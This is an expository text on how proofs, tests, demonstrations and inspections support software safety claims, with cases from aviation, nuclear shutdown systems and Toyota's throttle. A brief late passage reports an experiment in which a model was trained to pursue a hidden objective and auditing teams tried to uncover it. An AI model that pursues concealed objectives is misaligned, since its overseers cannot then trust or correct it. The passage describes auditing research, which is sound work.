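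If a program fails at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is exp(−rt). Suppose a tester sees no failures in t hours. If the true rate were r or more, the chance of this result would be at most exp(−rt). The tester can therefore claim, with confidence 1 − exp(−rt), that the rate is below r.

For 99 percent confidence, exp(−rt) must be 0.01, so rt must be about 4.6. The table shows how long the run has to be for different rates.

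| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Hours without failure | Time on one rig | Time on 100 rigs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 6 months | 2 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 53 years | 6 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 5,300 years | 53 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 5,300 years |

Aviation regulators associate the last rate with catastrophic failures. The times also assume that the software doesn't fail during testing. Bertolino and Strigini argue that if it does fail and a programmer repairs it, the testers have to start again from zero, because nobody can be sure that the repair made the program more reliable.

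### Butler and Finelli's argument

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines two ways to avoid these enormous test times and rejects both.

One way to predict a program's reliability is to extrapolate from the rate at which it improves. Testers record the failure rate after each repair, fit a curve and predict when the program will be good enough. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the curve to a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, at ten inputs a second. They estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The estimate assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

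Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Testers could measure the individual failure rates in a reasonable time and use them to calculate the joint rate.

The difficulty is showing that the failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, at least two versions would fail in the same hour about three times in ten billion hours. Now suppose the programmers shared a misunderstanding that makes two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run the system for a century and would probably never see this happen, but the true rate of joint failure would be over 300 times the rate they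 calculated by assuming independence.

Programmers working from the same specification make some of the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An experiment like this can show that unreliable programs do not fail independently, but it cannot confirm that extremely reliable ones do, because the testers would have to wait too long for a joint failure.

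Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that if software runs for t hours without failing, an engineer who had no strong initial opinion should give it about an even chance of running another t hours without failing. A thousand hours without failure on the rig therefore justifies only about even odds for the next thousand, which is far less assurance than an airliner needs.

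### Whether the tests resemble real use

All these calculations assume that the test inputs resemble those the software will receive in service. If the controller spends 4.6 billion hours at a steady 5 bar, it will never trip, so the run won't test whether it opens the valve in time. Using records from other plants requires the same assumption. If a controller ran for years without trouble at sites where nobody plugged in a laptop, that record isn't evidence that it will do so at a site where technicians plug one in every week.

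The tests should also be independent of each other and cover the states that the program reaches in service. Suppose the controller counts milliseconds since start-up in a 32-bit variable, which overflows after about 50 days. If the tester restarts the controller before every one-minute test, even a million tests will miss the overflow that a controller running continuously in service will reach.

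The oracle also has to detect every failure. If it misses half of them, a run with no reported failures supports only half as strong a claim, and the test has to run twice as long to support the original one.

### More modest targets

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs and are quick to test. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would match the expected time to a first failure at their target rate. They add that such systems are not usually real-time.

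The pressure controller reads its sensor 100 times a second, but it may have to open the valve only once a year. An engineer can therefore measure its failures per demand, meaning each time the pressure passes 8 bar, rather than per hour. To show with 99 percent confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, the engineer needs about 4,600 demands without a failure. At a minute each, that takes just over three days. Showing that it fails on fewer than one in 10,000 takes about a month. The engineer would have to vary the pressures realistically and include controllers that have been running for a long time, to catch faults like the overflow.

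Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who merely follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the levels of reliability people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ladkin (2005) advises engineers to stop claiming ultra-low failure rates that they cannot demonstrate.

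Engineers usually have some evidence of a program's reliability before they test it. They may have a proof of part of the program, or years of experience with similar ones. If that evidence justifies an even bet on a million hours without failure, a further thousand hours of testing without failure raises the figure only to about 1,001,000, on the simplest assumptions. Nearly all the confidence comes from the earlier evidence, so an assessor needs to examine that evidence.

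Bertolino and Strigini discuss a different target, the probability that the program has no faults. If that probability is 99 percent, the chance that a fault ever causes a failure is at most 1 percent, however long the program runs. To get the same assurance for ten years from a failure rate alone, the controller's rate would have to be below about three failures in ten trillion cycles. Testers can also concentrate on the inputs most likely to expose faults, instead of imitating real use. That makes the target attractive for a program as small as the controller. It is much less promising for a large program, because large programs usually contain faults, and many run reliably for years anyway.

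## Demonstrability: showing compliance by operating the product

Regulators and engineers use "demonstrate" in two senses. In the broad sense, demonstrating compliance means showing it with any accepted evidence. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents in the United States. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), it uses the broad sense when it explains that makers of large aeroplanes must demonstrate "through analysis, test, or both" that a design meets the rules. In this sense, a proof of R1 demonstrates compliance with R1, and "demonstrability" means almost the same as "verifiability".

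In the narrow sense, demonstration is the verification method in which people operate the product without taking detailed measurements. Demonstrability is the extent to which operating the product in this way can show compliance.

Both senses can appear in the same document. The FAA's *Emergency Evacuation Demonstrations* (2012) gives guidance on demonstrating compliance "using an actual demonstration", and then on demonstrating it with analysis and testing instead.

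### What a successful demonstration establishes

R3, that an operator can close the valve from the panel, suits a demonstration because the answer is yes or no and anyone in the room can see it. It also concerns a person using the product, which is hard to verify by proof or calculation. R2 is unsuitable because nobody can judge 50 ms by eye. R1 is unsuitable because it requires the valve command to stay in range always, and a demonstration covers only the period observed.

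One successful demonstration is enough to show that something can happen, but it is weak evidence that the same thing will always happen or that something else never will. Many requirements that use "can" are more general than they look. For example, a requirement that the operator can close a valve means that every operator on the rota must be able to close it whenever closing it matters, but a demonstration involves one operator on one occasion.

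How much the demonstration shows therefore depends on when the operator presses the button. At 5 bar, before the controller has tripped, the valve is already closed, so pressing the button shows nothing. At 9 bar, after a trip, the controller commands the valve to 75 percent open every 10 ms. If the programmer made the button send a single "close" command, the controller would reopen the valve on the next cycle, and the observers would see it barely move.

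Engineers can also choose the person who will find the task hardest. Suppose a requirement says that pilots within a certain range of heights can reach all the controls. If the pilot with the shortest reach can do it, pilots with longer arms presumably can too, unless their longer legs get in the way. This inference is a form of analysis, and the demonstration supports a general claim only as far as the analysis is sound. Choosing an unusually capable person makes it harder to generalize. If a test pilot recovers an aircraft from an extreme manoeuvre, that shows the aircraft can recover, but not whether an airline pilot could do the same.

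### The 90-second evacuation

The best-known demonstration in aviation is the evacuation of a full airliner. For aeroplanes with more than 44 passenger seats, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires the manufacturer to show that everyone on board can reach the ground within 90 seconds under simulated emergency conditions. The time limit makes the trial partly a test by NASA's definition. But manufacturers normally run it once, and the main result is pass or fail, so it shares the strengths and weaknesses of other demonstrations.

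The FAA's guidance is designed to make the trial realistic. The cabin is dark except for emergency lighting, and bags, pillows and blankets lie in the aisles. The crew may use only one exit from each pair, and nobody on board knows in advance which ones will work. People on board first learn that the trial has begun when the cabin lights go out. Timing stops when the last person has both feet on the ground.

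If the trial fails, the manufacturer must find and correct the cause before repeating the trial with different people. Without that rule, a manufacturer might pass just by repeating the trial. A design with a 30 percent chance of passing each trial would have about a 66 percent chance of passing at least one of three.

Airbus carried out the evacuation trial for its A380 in Hamburg on 26 March 2006. Daly, a journalist who took part, reports in *Airbus A380 evacuation trial full report* that Airbus had considered modelling the evacuation instead, but the European and US regulators decided that the aircraft's size and second deck made a live trial unavoidable. Daly reached the nearest door within seconds and found a flight attendant shouting that it did not work.

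All 873 people, including 18 cabin crew and two pilots, got out in 78 seconds through eight of the 16 doors. *Over in a Flash* (Rosenkrans, 2007) gives figures for each door, taken from videos. To empty the aircraft in 90 seconds, an average of 1.2 people per second had to leave through each door, and the actual rates ranged from about 1.3 to 1.8. One passenger stepped out towards a slide, then turned back and grabbed the door frame, and others jumped past for about four seconds. Thirty-three passengers were hurt, one with a broken femur.

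The trial also revealed a design problem. A crowd on one overwing slide made its inflated barrier fold outwards for about 17 seconds, and about half a dozen people lost their balance or fell. Airbus later reinforced the barrier. The aircraft had passed with 12 seconds to spare, so the evacuation time alone would not have shown the problem.

The result is strong evidence that 873 people can leave an A380 in 90 seconds under those conditions, but much weaker evidence of how often they would, since a design that would fail half of all such trials still has a 50% chance of passing a single one. In *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification* (1993), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a single trial gives neither a margin of error nor a confidence level.

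Real emergencies are also harsher than a demonstration, in which participants know they are in no danger and face no smoke, fire or injury. Daly thought the least realistic part was that nothing except darkness suggested an emergency. Daly did not understand the commands, which were shouted in German, and believed that a command in English and the sights and sounds of a real emergency would have saved a second or two. So not all the artificial conditions make the result look better, although the Office of Technology Assessment judged the overall effect to be optimistic.

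The choice of passengers is the most disputed condition. The rules for the A380 required at least 35 percent to be over 50 and at least 40 percent to be women, but everyone had to be in normal health. Dolls stood in for small children. Half the volunteers were Airbus employees, and half were members of local gyms. In OPB's *FAA bill would force the agency to craft ‘real world’ rules* (2024), Senator Tammy Duckworth objects that the FAA's own evacuation tests included no children, nobody over 60 and nobody with a disability. These omissions could matter a great deal, because in FAA trials in the 1970s, disabled passengers in window seats spent half their total evacuation time getting to the aisle.

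Even an unrealistic trial can be useful for comparing aircraft if the conditions stay the same. The FAA describes the evacuation trial this way, as a benchmark that every new design has to meet. Used as a benchmark, the trial supports the claim that the A380 is no worse than earlier aircraft by this measure, which is different from the claim that passengers would escape a burning A380 in 90 seconds.

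### Replacing the trial with analysis

The regulation allows a combination of analysis and testing to replace a full trial if the FAA finds that the data would be equivalent. The main argument for this is that people get hurt in full trials. The FAA counted 269 injuries among 5,797 participants in 19 trials between 1972 and 1991, and the Office of Technology Assessment gives higher figures for the same period.

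In 1982 Boeing proposed calculating an aircraft's evacuation time by adding up the times of each stage, as measured in earlier trials. Suppose two doors are each ready after 12 seconds and then pass 1.5 people per second. If 220 passengers divide equally between them, each door needs 12 + 110/1.5, or about 85 seconds, and the aircraft meets the 90-second limit. But if 130 go to one door and 90 to the other, the busier door needs about 99 seconds, and the aircraft fails. The outcome depends on how well the crew redirect passengers, which is the hardest part to calculate.

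A dispute over the Boeing 747 exposed another gap. In 1984 Boeing proposed to deactivate one of the aircraft's five pairs of main-deck exits and reduce the passenger limit from 550 to 440. With half the exits working, that is 110 people per door either way, so the calculation gives the same evacuation time even though some passengers would have much further to go. An FAA regional office approved the change based on analysis, but flight attendants' unions protested, and the head of the FAA announced his disapproval at a congressional hearing in 1985. In 1989 the FAA prohibited manufacturers and airlines from increasing the distance between exits beyond 60 feet.

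McDonnell Douglas tried a compromise in 1992, when it wanted approval for 410 passengers on its MD-11. It measured how fast people went through the doors without slides, calculated that 62 seconds on ramps was equivalent to 90 seconds on slides, and then emptied a full cabin onto ramps in 56 seconds. Four people had minor injuries, and the FAA accepted the result. The trial included the crowd and the crew but not the slides, so it would not have revealed a problem like the A380's folding barrier.

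Staff at Douglas considered their model more credible than a full trial because so many human factors affect a trial. Those factors do make a trial hard to repeat, but they would also affect an emergency. According to Rosenkrans, an Airbus official said at a 2006 air safety seminar in Paris that software could not yet simulate the bottlenecks and confusion at the top of the slides, and that the company could not support demonstration by simulation alone.

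The FAA's current guidance is a reasonable compromise. The agency will consider analysis for any aircraft, but the analysis has to be conservative and draw mainly on successful full-scale trials. This works best for a variant of an aircraft that people have already evacuated in a trial, and it becomes less convincing the more a design differs from the aircraft tested.

Duckworth and Baldwin (2026) object that the FAA certified the Boeing 787 from an analysis of earlier twin-aisle aircraft, without a full evacuation. They also object that the analysis does not reflect today's passengers, who include more older and disabled people. A full trial under the existing rules would address only the first objection, because the participants would be healthy adults. Congress had ordered the FAA to study its evacuation standards by May 2025, and the two senators were still urging it to finish a year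 later.

### Pilots' responses to MCAS

The evacuation trial includes blocked doors, which make an emergency difficult, but Boeing's simulator assessments for the 737 MAX left out comparable complications. In the two crashes, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down. It moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, when either of two sensors indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow.

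Boeing had to judge how dangerous an unintended MCAS activation would be. Pilots flew an engineering simulator in which Boeing made the stabiliser move as far and as fast as MCAS could move it. They saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing concluded, partly from these assessments and partly from assumptions based on FAA guidance, that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it. It classified the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

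According to the NTSB, the simulation did not include a failed sensor. On the accident flights, the sensor's false reading also triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed, and activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots on those flights therefore had to recognise several problems at once instead of the single one simulated.

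Boeing told the NTSB that the assessment concerned the response to unwanted MCAS activation "regardless of underlying cause". But the cause affected what the pilots saw and heard, so leaving it out removed much of what made the situation confusing.

On the first accident flight, operated by Lion Air, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few activations. But a different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several activations, they switched off the electric trim, continued with manual trim and landed safely.

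One crew did land, so pilots could handle the failure, and a fully realistic demonstration with that crew might have succeeded. But the safety assessment depended on the much stronger claim that pilots would respond promptly and correctly. None of the three crews the NTSB examined, including the one that landed, responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots.

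### Planning a demonstration of R3

These cases suggest that an ordinary plant operator, not the programmer who designed the button, should operate the panel in a demonstration of R3. NASA advises engineers to match users' size, skills, training, clothing and equipment, so if operators wear thick gloves at work, the person at the panel should too. Where possible, several operators should take part, including the least experienced.

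The organisers should write down what counts as a pass before anyone presses the button. Otherwise, if the valve closes only on the third press, somebody will be tempted to call that a success. INCOSE (2016), the systems engineers' professional body, offers a template that restates the requirement as a fact and adds numbers. For R3, the criterion might be that the valve closes fully on the first press, at 9 bar after a trip, and stays closed until the operator releases it.

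Meeting the criterion may not be enough for approval. Before the A380 trial, the regulators reserved the right to refuse approval even if everyone got out in time, for instance if an exceptional flight attendant had cleared a blockage that another might not have.

The failure also has to be realistic. Suppose operators need the button because the pressure sensor may stick at 9 bar, which would hold the valve open while the vessel empties. The organisers could imitate this by forcing the valve open and asking the operator to close it, much as Boeing moved the stabiliser directly. The operator would probably succeed. If they instead feed the controller a false reading, the panel shows 9 bar and the high-pressure alarm sounds, so a sensible operator may well leave the valve open. The controller would still meet R3, because the operator could have closed the valve, but any safety assessment that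 relied on the operator closing it would be wrong.

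## Inspectability: judging an artefact by examining it

Inspectability is the extent to which people can judge compliance by examining an artefact without running it. R4 is the clearest example, because an inspector only has to compare the limit in the code with the approved value. Inspectability depends on whether the examiner has access to the artefact, can understand it, knows what to compare it with, and can finish in the time available.

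R4 easily meets all four, but inspection would fail if any were missing. For example, an inspector who has the source code but no record of the approved limit can read the 8 but can't tell whether it is right.

It is much harder to show that the code contains nothing it should not. Asmis writes that regulators approving software primarily need evidence that it meets its requirements and "does nothing unsafe". An inspector can check R4 by looking for one number, but to rule out unwanted code they have to read every line and know why it is there. The controller's leftover diagnostic routine, which holds the valve shut whenever a technician plugs in a laptop, consists of ordinary statements, and an inspector who assumes that somebody wanted the routine will find nothing wrong with them.

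Inspectability differs from auditability, because signed minutes might show that four people read the code for an hour, but not whether the limit is 8 or 80. It also differs from explainability, because a panel message such as "valve open: three readings above 8 bar" explains what the controller did but would not reveal the laptop routine.

### Fagan's inspections

In 1976 Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, set out a formal method that IBM used for both designs and code. It has five steps:

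1. Overview: the team learns what the program does and how it fits together. Fagan considered this unnecessary for code.
2. Preparation: each member studies the material alone, along with a list of the errors that recent inspections found most often.
3. Inspection: a reader, usually the programmer who wrote the code, paraphrases it aloud, covering every branch at least once. The others ask questions, and the moderator notes each error. Nobody looks for solutions at this stage.
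4. Rework: the author fixes the errors.
5. Follow-up: the moderator checks the fixes. If more than 5 percent of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

A typical team has a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester. The moderator should preferably come from an unrelated project. Sessions last no more than two hours, because teams find fewer errors after that. Fagan also insisted that managers should not use the results to judge programmers' performance.

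For operating systems and similar software, Fagan suggested preparing at 125 lines an hour and inspecting at 150. If the controller had 150 lines of code, each person would need a little over an hour to prepare and an hour for the meeting, so the team would spend about nine person-hours before any repairs.

Inspections raised coding productivity by 23 percent on part of a large operating system, even counting the time they took, because programmers spent less time on repairs. In later testing, the inspected code had 38 percent fewer errors per thousand lines than code reviewed in walk-throughs, which are less formal meetings led by the author. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of one program found 38 errors per thousand statements. Programmers found another 8 in unit testing and while preparing for the acceptance test, and none appeared in six months of use, so inspections had found 82 percent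 of the known errors. In another case, they found about two thirds.

These percentages leave out errors nobody found, so the true figures may be lower. Fagan also warned that IBM's results depended on many factors and might not apply everywhere.

### What later studies found

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) examined the effect of team size. Over 18 months, professional developers at Lucent Technologies carried out 88 inspections of a compiler that some of them were writing. The researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each team, besides the code's author, and sometimes had two teams inspect the same code. Two reviewers found more defects than one, but four found no more than two. Splitting four reviewers into two teams did not help either.

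Only 18 percent of the issues the teams recorded were true defects, such as violations of the requirements. Sixty percent concerned readability or coding style, and 22 percent needed no change. A long list of comments is therefore weak evidence that reviewers have understood what the code does.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many defects remain by comparing what two reviewers found. If one finds six defects, the other finds five, and only one defect is on both lists, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 1 = 30. The reviewers found 10 different defects between them, so an estimated 20 remain. Porter and colleagues rejected this method for their data, partly because reviewers often found no defects in common. When two careful reviewers find entirely different defects, they have probably missed others.

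Reviewers also tend to find the kinds of fault they already know. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review about 140 lines of code with a planted security flaw. One version allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which a user's input becomes part of a database command. The other failed to reject negative numbers. Of the 80 people given the first version, 52 found the flaw, but only 14 of the 66 given the second found the less familiar one. The researchers then told those who had missed their flaw that the code contained a vulnerability. Another 20 people found it, but 60 still did not, including 45 with the negative-number version. Inattention explains some of the failures, but many reviewers apparently did not know what to look for.

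This fits earlier research, cited in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), which found that reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found. For the controller, a reviewer who understands pressure sensors may find more defects than two extra programmers would.

Many companies now use a lighter process where a colleague reads each change before it is added to the main program. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) identified 516 such reviews that caught security defects in Google's Chromium OS, and 239 defects that reviewers missed. These numbers do not give a detection rate, because the study collected the two groups differently and nobody knows how many defects remain undiscovered.

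### The Darlington shutdown systems

At the Darlington nuclear station, near Toronto, the regulator had access to the shutdown systems' code but could not judge it. Each of the four reactors has two independent shutdown systems, one that drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core and one that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. They were Canada's first nuclear safety systems to rely on software, with about 20,000 lines of Fortran and Pascal and 6,000 lines of assembly code between them.

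Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, interviewed people on both sides of the dispute that followed. The operator, Ontario Hydro, had tested the software extensively and knew of no safety problem. But the regulator found the documents hard to review, and its adviser, the computer scientist David Parnas, concluded that nobody could tell from them whether the software was adequate. He recommended a redesign, but Ontario Hydro refused, arguing that the existing code had a good history and that rewriting it would be more dangerous. In 1989 the two sides agreed instead on an inspection, which had to show that the code matched its specification and did nothing else.

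Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe how it worked:

1. Engineers wrote the required behaviour as mathematical tables.
2. Analysts derived a function table from each subprogram, giving its outputs directly in terms of its inputs, without the intermediate variables.
3. A separate team compared the two sets of tables and worked out whether each difference affected the software's behaviour.
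4. The operator and developer presented the results to the regulator at a meeting that an independent consultant chaired.

For the controller, leaving out the operator's button, the comparison might look like this:

| State and pressure | Required command | Code, no laptop | Code, laptop connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tripped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tripped, 6 bar or below | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tripped, between 6 and 10 bar | 25(p − 6) | 25(p − 6) | 0 |
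| Tripped, 10 bar or above | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The code needs two columns because its command depends on an input the specification does not mention. An analyst who derives the table from the code therefore finds the laptop routine without having to suspect it exists. The rows cover every pressure without overlapping, so the analyst can see that no case is missing. Slides from McMaster University (2002) contrast this approach with Fagan's, in which people read the code in sequence and paraphrase it informally.

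The Darlington inspection took about 35 person-years, and the specifications, code and proofs for each system filled 25 three-inch binders. Assuming 220 working days a year, the inspection averaged between three and four lines of code per person per day. The developers in Porter and colleagues' study typically needed 22 person-hours to inspect a thousand lines, which is about a hundred times faster.

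Ontario Hydro had expected to save 1 million Canadian dollars by using computers. The verification cost about 4 million, a quarter of the total for the shutdown computers. Craigen and colleagues report that problems with the shutdown systems also delayed the licence by at least two or three months, and that each month cost the company 20 million dollars in interest.

The participants disagreed about what the inspection had achieved. Parnas said it exposed a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documentation, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Ontario Hydro and the developer said it had found no safety-related problems. But Rick Hohendorf, who led the work on the code's tables, valued the detailed review because, in Ontario Hydro's experience, nobody outside the development group would otherwise examine the code closely.

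The regulator let the first reactor run at full power in February 1990 but required Ontario Hydro to redesign the software. It feared that any change to the old code would mean repeating the whole inspection. For the new version, engineers used tables from the start and checked the design against the requirements, then the code against the design, so each comparison was smaller. Lawford and Wassyng complain that people who want to dismiss these tables often cite the cost of the original project.

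The regulator went through only a slice of the new software with the developers, who could not predict which slice it would choose. Wassyng and colleagues argue that this should be enough if the regulator is also satisfied with the people and the process. Suppose the regulator picks 20 of a system's 200 modules at random. If 20 of the 200 are faulty, it has almost a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If only one is faulty, the chance is 10 percent. Inspecting a slice is therefore a good way to detect careless work throughout a system but a poor way to find a single dangerous mistake.

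### Toyota's throttle control

Two investigations of Toyota's electronic throttle control reached different conclusions, partly because the investigators had different access and information. After drivers reported that their cars accelerated by themselves, the US road safety regulator asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. NASA's engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of code and tested the hardware. In 2011 they reported finding no electronic cause for the large throttle openings that drivers described. They added that the system was too complex for them to prove that it could not cause such openings, so their findings did not vindicate it.

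In October 2013 Michael Barr, an expert in embedded software, testified for the plaintiffs in an Oklahoma trial about a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry. Barr said that the throttle software was defective, that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop an important task and leave the throttle open, and that the safeguards would not reliably detect this. The jury awarded $3 million in damages, and Toyota settled before jurors could add punitive damages.

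Barr's team had read source code that NASA's engineers had not seen, for a second chip that monitored the main processor. NASA had understood that the main processor's memory could detect and correct errors, but Barr testified that the 2005 Camry's could not. Toyota had told NASA that the software used 41 percent of its stack, while Barr calculated that it could use 94 percent, not counting recursion. Inspectors who rely on wrong information about the hardware or the stack can reach the wrong conclusion even if they read all the code correctly.

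NASA also had less time with the code than Barr's team did. It had less than a year, and at Fagan's rate of 150 lines an hour, one team meeting for four hours a day would need about 470 working days to go through 280,000 lines. NASA therefore relied heavily on analysis tools.

The two investigations also had different aims. NASA was looking for the cause of many reported incidents, whereas Barr had to judge whether the software was defective and had probably caused one crash. Barr could describe how the throttle might stick open, but there was no record of the task stopping in that crash. His testimony is therefore stronger evidence about the code's quality than about the cause of the crash, and is consistent with NASA's refusal to rule out an electronic fault.

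### Reviewing code written by AI

AI agents make the time condition harder to meet because they can write code much faster than people can read it. At Fagan's rate, a team would need about 67 hours of meetings to inspect 10,000 lines.

People who read AI-written code find problems that tests miss. In 2025 the research organisation METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source projects. The agent's work passed the projects' own tests 38 percent of the time, but reviewers judged that none of the work they read was ready to merge. In 2026 METR asked project maintainers to review changes by several later models. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Many of the objections concerned code quality rather than wrong behaviour, so these figures do not measure how often the code was dangerous. Newer models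 may do better.

AI tools can do some of the reviewing. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its automatic reviewer commented on about a third of the changes its coding agent had written by itself, and that nearly half of those comments led someone to change the code. These figures do not show how many faults the reviewer missed, and OpenAI had deliberately accepted missing some in exchange for fewer false alarms. If the writer and reviewer are versions of the same model, they may also share misunderstandings, just as separate teams of programmers do.

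A better measure would be to plant faults in AI-written code, as Braz and colleagues did in the code for their own study, and count how many each reviewer finds. Until such figures exist for safety-critical software, an assessor has little basis for accepting an AI review in place of an independent human one.

### Trained weights

A neural network's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone with the file can read them all. For a very small network, this can be enough. Let relu(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Once the controller has tripped, a network with two internal units can calculate its command exactly:

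command = 25 × relu(p − 6) − 25 × relu(p − 10)

At 8 bar this gives 50 − 0 = 50, and at 12 bar it gives 150 − 50 = 100. An inspector can follow the calculation but cannot judge any number in it separately, because whether a number is acceptable depends on the rest of the formula. For example, if the first 25 were 26, the command at 12 bar would be 106, which breaks R1.

Different numbers can also produce the same behaviour. Replacing 25 × relu(p − 6) with 12.5 × relu(2p − 12) changes every number in that term but none of the results. Training usually produces far more numbers than this, and nobody chooses them individually. A network could learn to trip at 8 bar without containing the number 8, so an inspector checking R4 would have no line to look up. Reading a billion weights at one per second would take about 32 years, and the inspector would have no list of correct values to compare them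 with.

Delseny and colleagues similarly argue that tests to cover each parameter would be neither feasible nor useful, because the model's behaviour depends on all the parameters together. Some other trained models are easier to inspect. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of explicit comparisons, and they point out that these comparisons fully describe the decision process and provide low-level requirements for the software.

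Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network do. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced some of the internal steps a version of the company's Claude model took to answer particular prompts. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even with a perfect account of one answer, certifiers would still not know what the model does with other inputs.

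Another Anthropic experiment that year was closer to an inspection. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth could only use the model through its ordinary interface, and failed. Access helped, but some of the clues came from the training data, so the result does not show that the weights alone would have been enough.

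Such methods can already help an inspector decide what to test, but finding one planted objective does not show that a model contains no others. The Darlington analysts could claim that each subprogram did nothing outside its specification because their tables described everything it did, and they could compare every entry with the specification.

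## How the four kinds of evidence combine and replace one another

A proof, a test, a demonstration and an inspection of the same program can support different claims. A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. A test covers the cases someone ran, and supports claims about other cases only if those it ran are a fair sample. A demonstration shows how the program behaved on one occasion. An inspection examines how the program is written, from which a reader may be able to work out how it behaves.

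The table shows how far each kind of evidence gets with the pressure controller's requirements.

| | Proof | Test | Demonstration | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: command from 0 to 100 percent | Every pressure | Can refute it but not establish it | Only the period watched | Possible if the code is short |
| R2: command within 50 ms | Only with a timing model of the processor | The runs measured | Too fast to see | Finds unlimited loops, but gives no time |
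| R3: operator can close the valve | Covers the code but not the operator | Covers the signal from button to valve | The operators who took part | Shows that the code reads the button |
| R4: limit is the approved value | The limit is 8, but not that anyone approved 8 | Roughly where the controller trips | Roughly where the controller trips | Code and approval record |

A requirement can have one of the four properties and lack another. R1 is provable but not testable, because no finite number of runs can establish it. In *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, Brown, Delseny and colleagues make the same point about requirements that contain "always" or "never". R2 can be testable but not provable if nobody can model the processor's timing. If a supplier delivers only the executable, an assessor can test that 9 bar gives 75 percent but has no readable formula to inspect.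 R4 is inspectable but not testable, because running the program doesn't show what somebody approved. R3 is demonstrable but not provable, because there is no mathematical model of an operator in thick gloves looking for a button.

Demonstrability and testability overlap the most, but a test can't always replace a demonstration. A machine that pressed a button 10,000 times would test the wiring thoroughly but wouldn't show whether operators can find the button.

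### When a proof may replace a test

One kind of evidence can replace another if it supports at least as strong a claim about the same thing. A proof usually supports a stronger claim than a test, but the proof is often about source code, while the test is about executable code on a real computer.

DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the aviation software standard, mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative. Developers who used them had trouble getting credit for their proofs. One complaint, quoted in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), was that there were no objective criteria for evaluating such a project. RTCA responded with DO-333, a supplement that it published alongside DO-178C. Brown and colleagues, who worked on the draft, list conditions that a proof has to meet:

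- The notation has a precise mathematical meaning.
- The developer justifies the claim that the method is sound.
- The developer states and justifies every assumption, such as the range of a sensor.
- If the proof is about source code, the developer shows that the proved property still holds after compilation.

Someone also has to check the translation from English into mathematics. The formal statement may be stricter than the requirement but not looser. Proving that the valve command stays between 1 and 99 would establish R1, but proving that it stays between −1 and 101 would not.

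Structural coverage needs a substitute too, because a proof doesn't execute any statements. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe the four checks that DO-333 uses instead:

- **Cover:** there is a proof or other evidence for every requirement, and someone has verified the assumptions.
- **Complete:** the requirements specify an output for every input. If they gave the controller's command only for pressures above 8 bar, the program could do anything at 7 bar without violating them.
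- **Dataflow:** outputs depend only on the inputs they should.
- **Extraneous:** no code lacks a requirement, including code that can never run.

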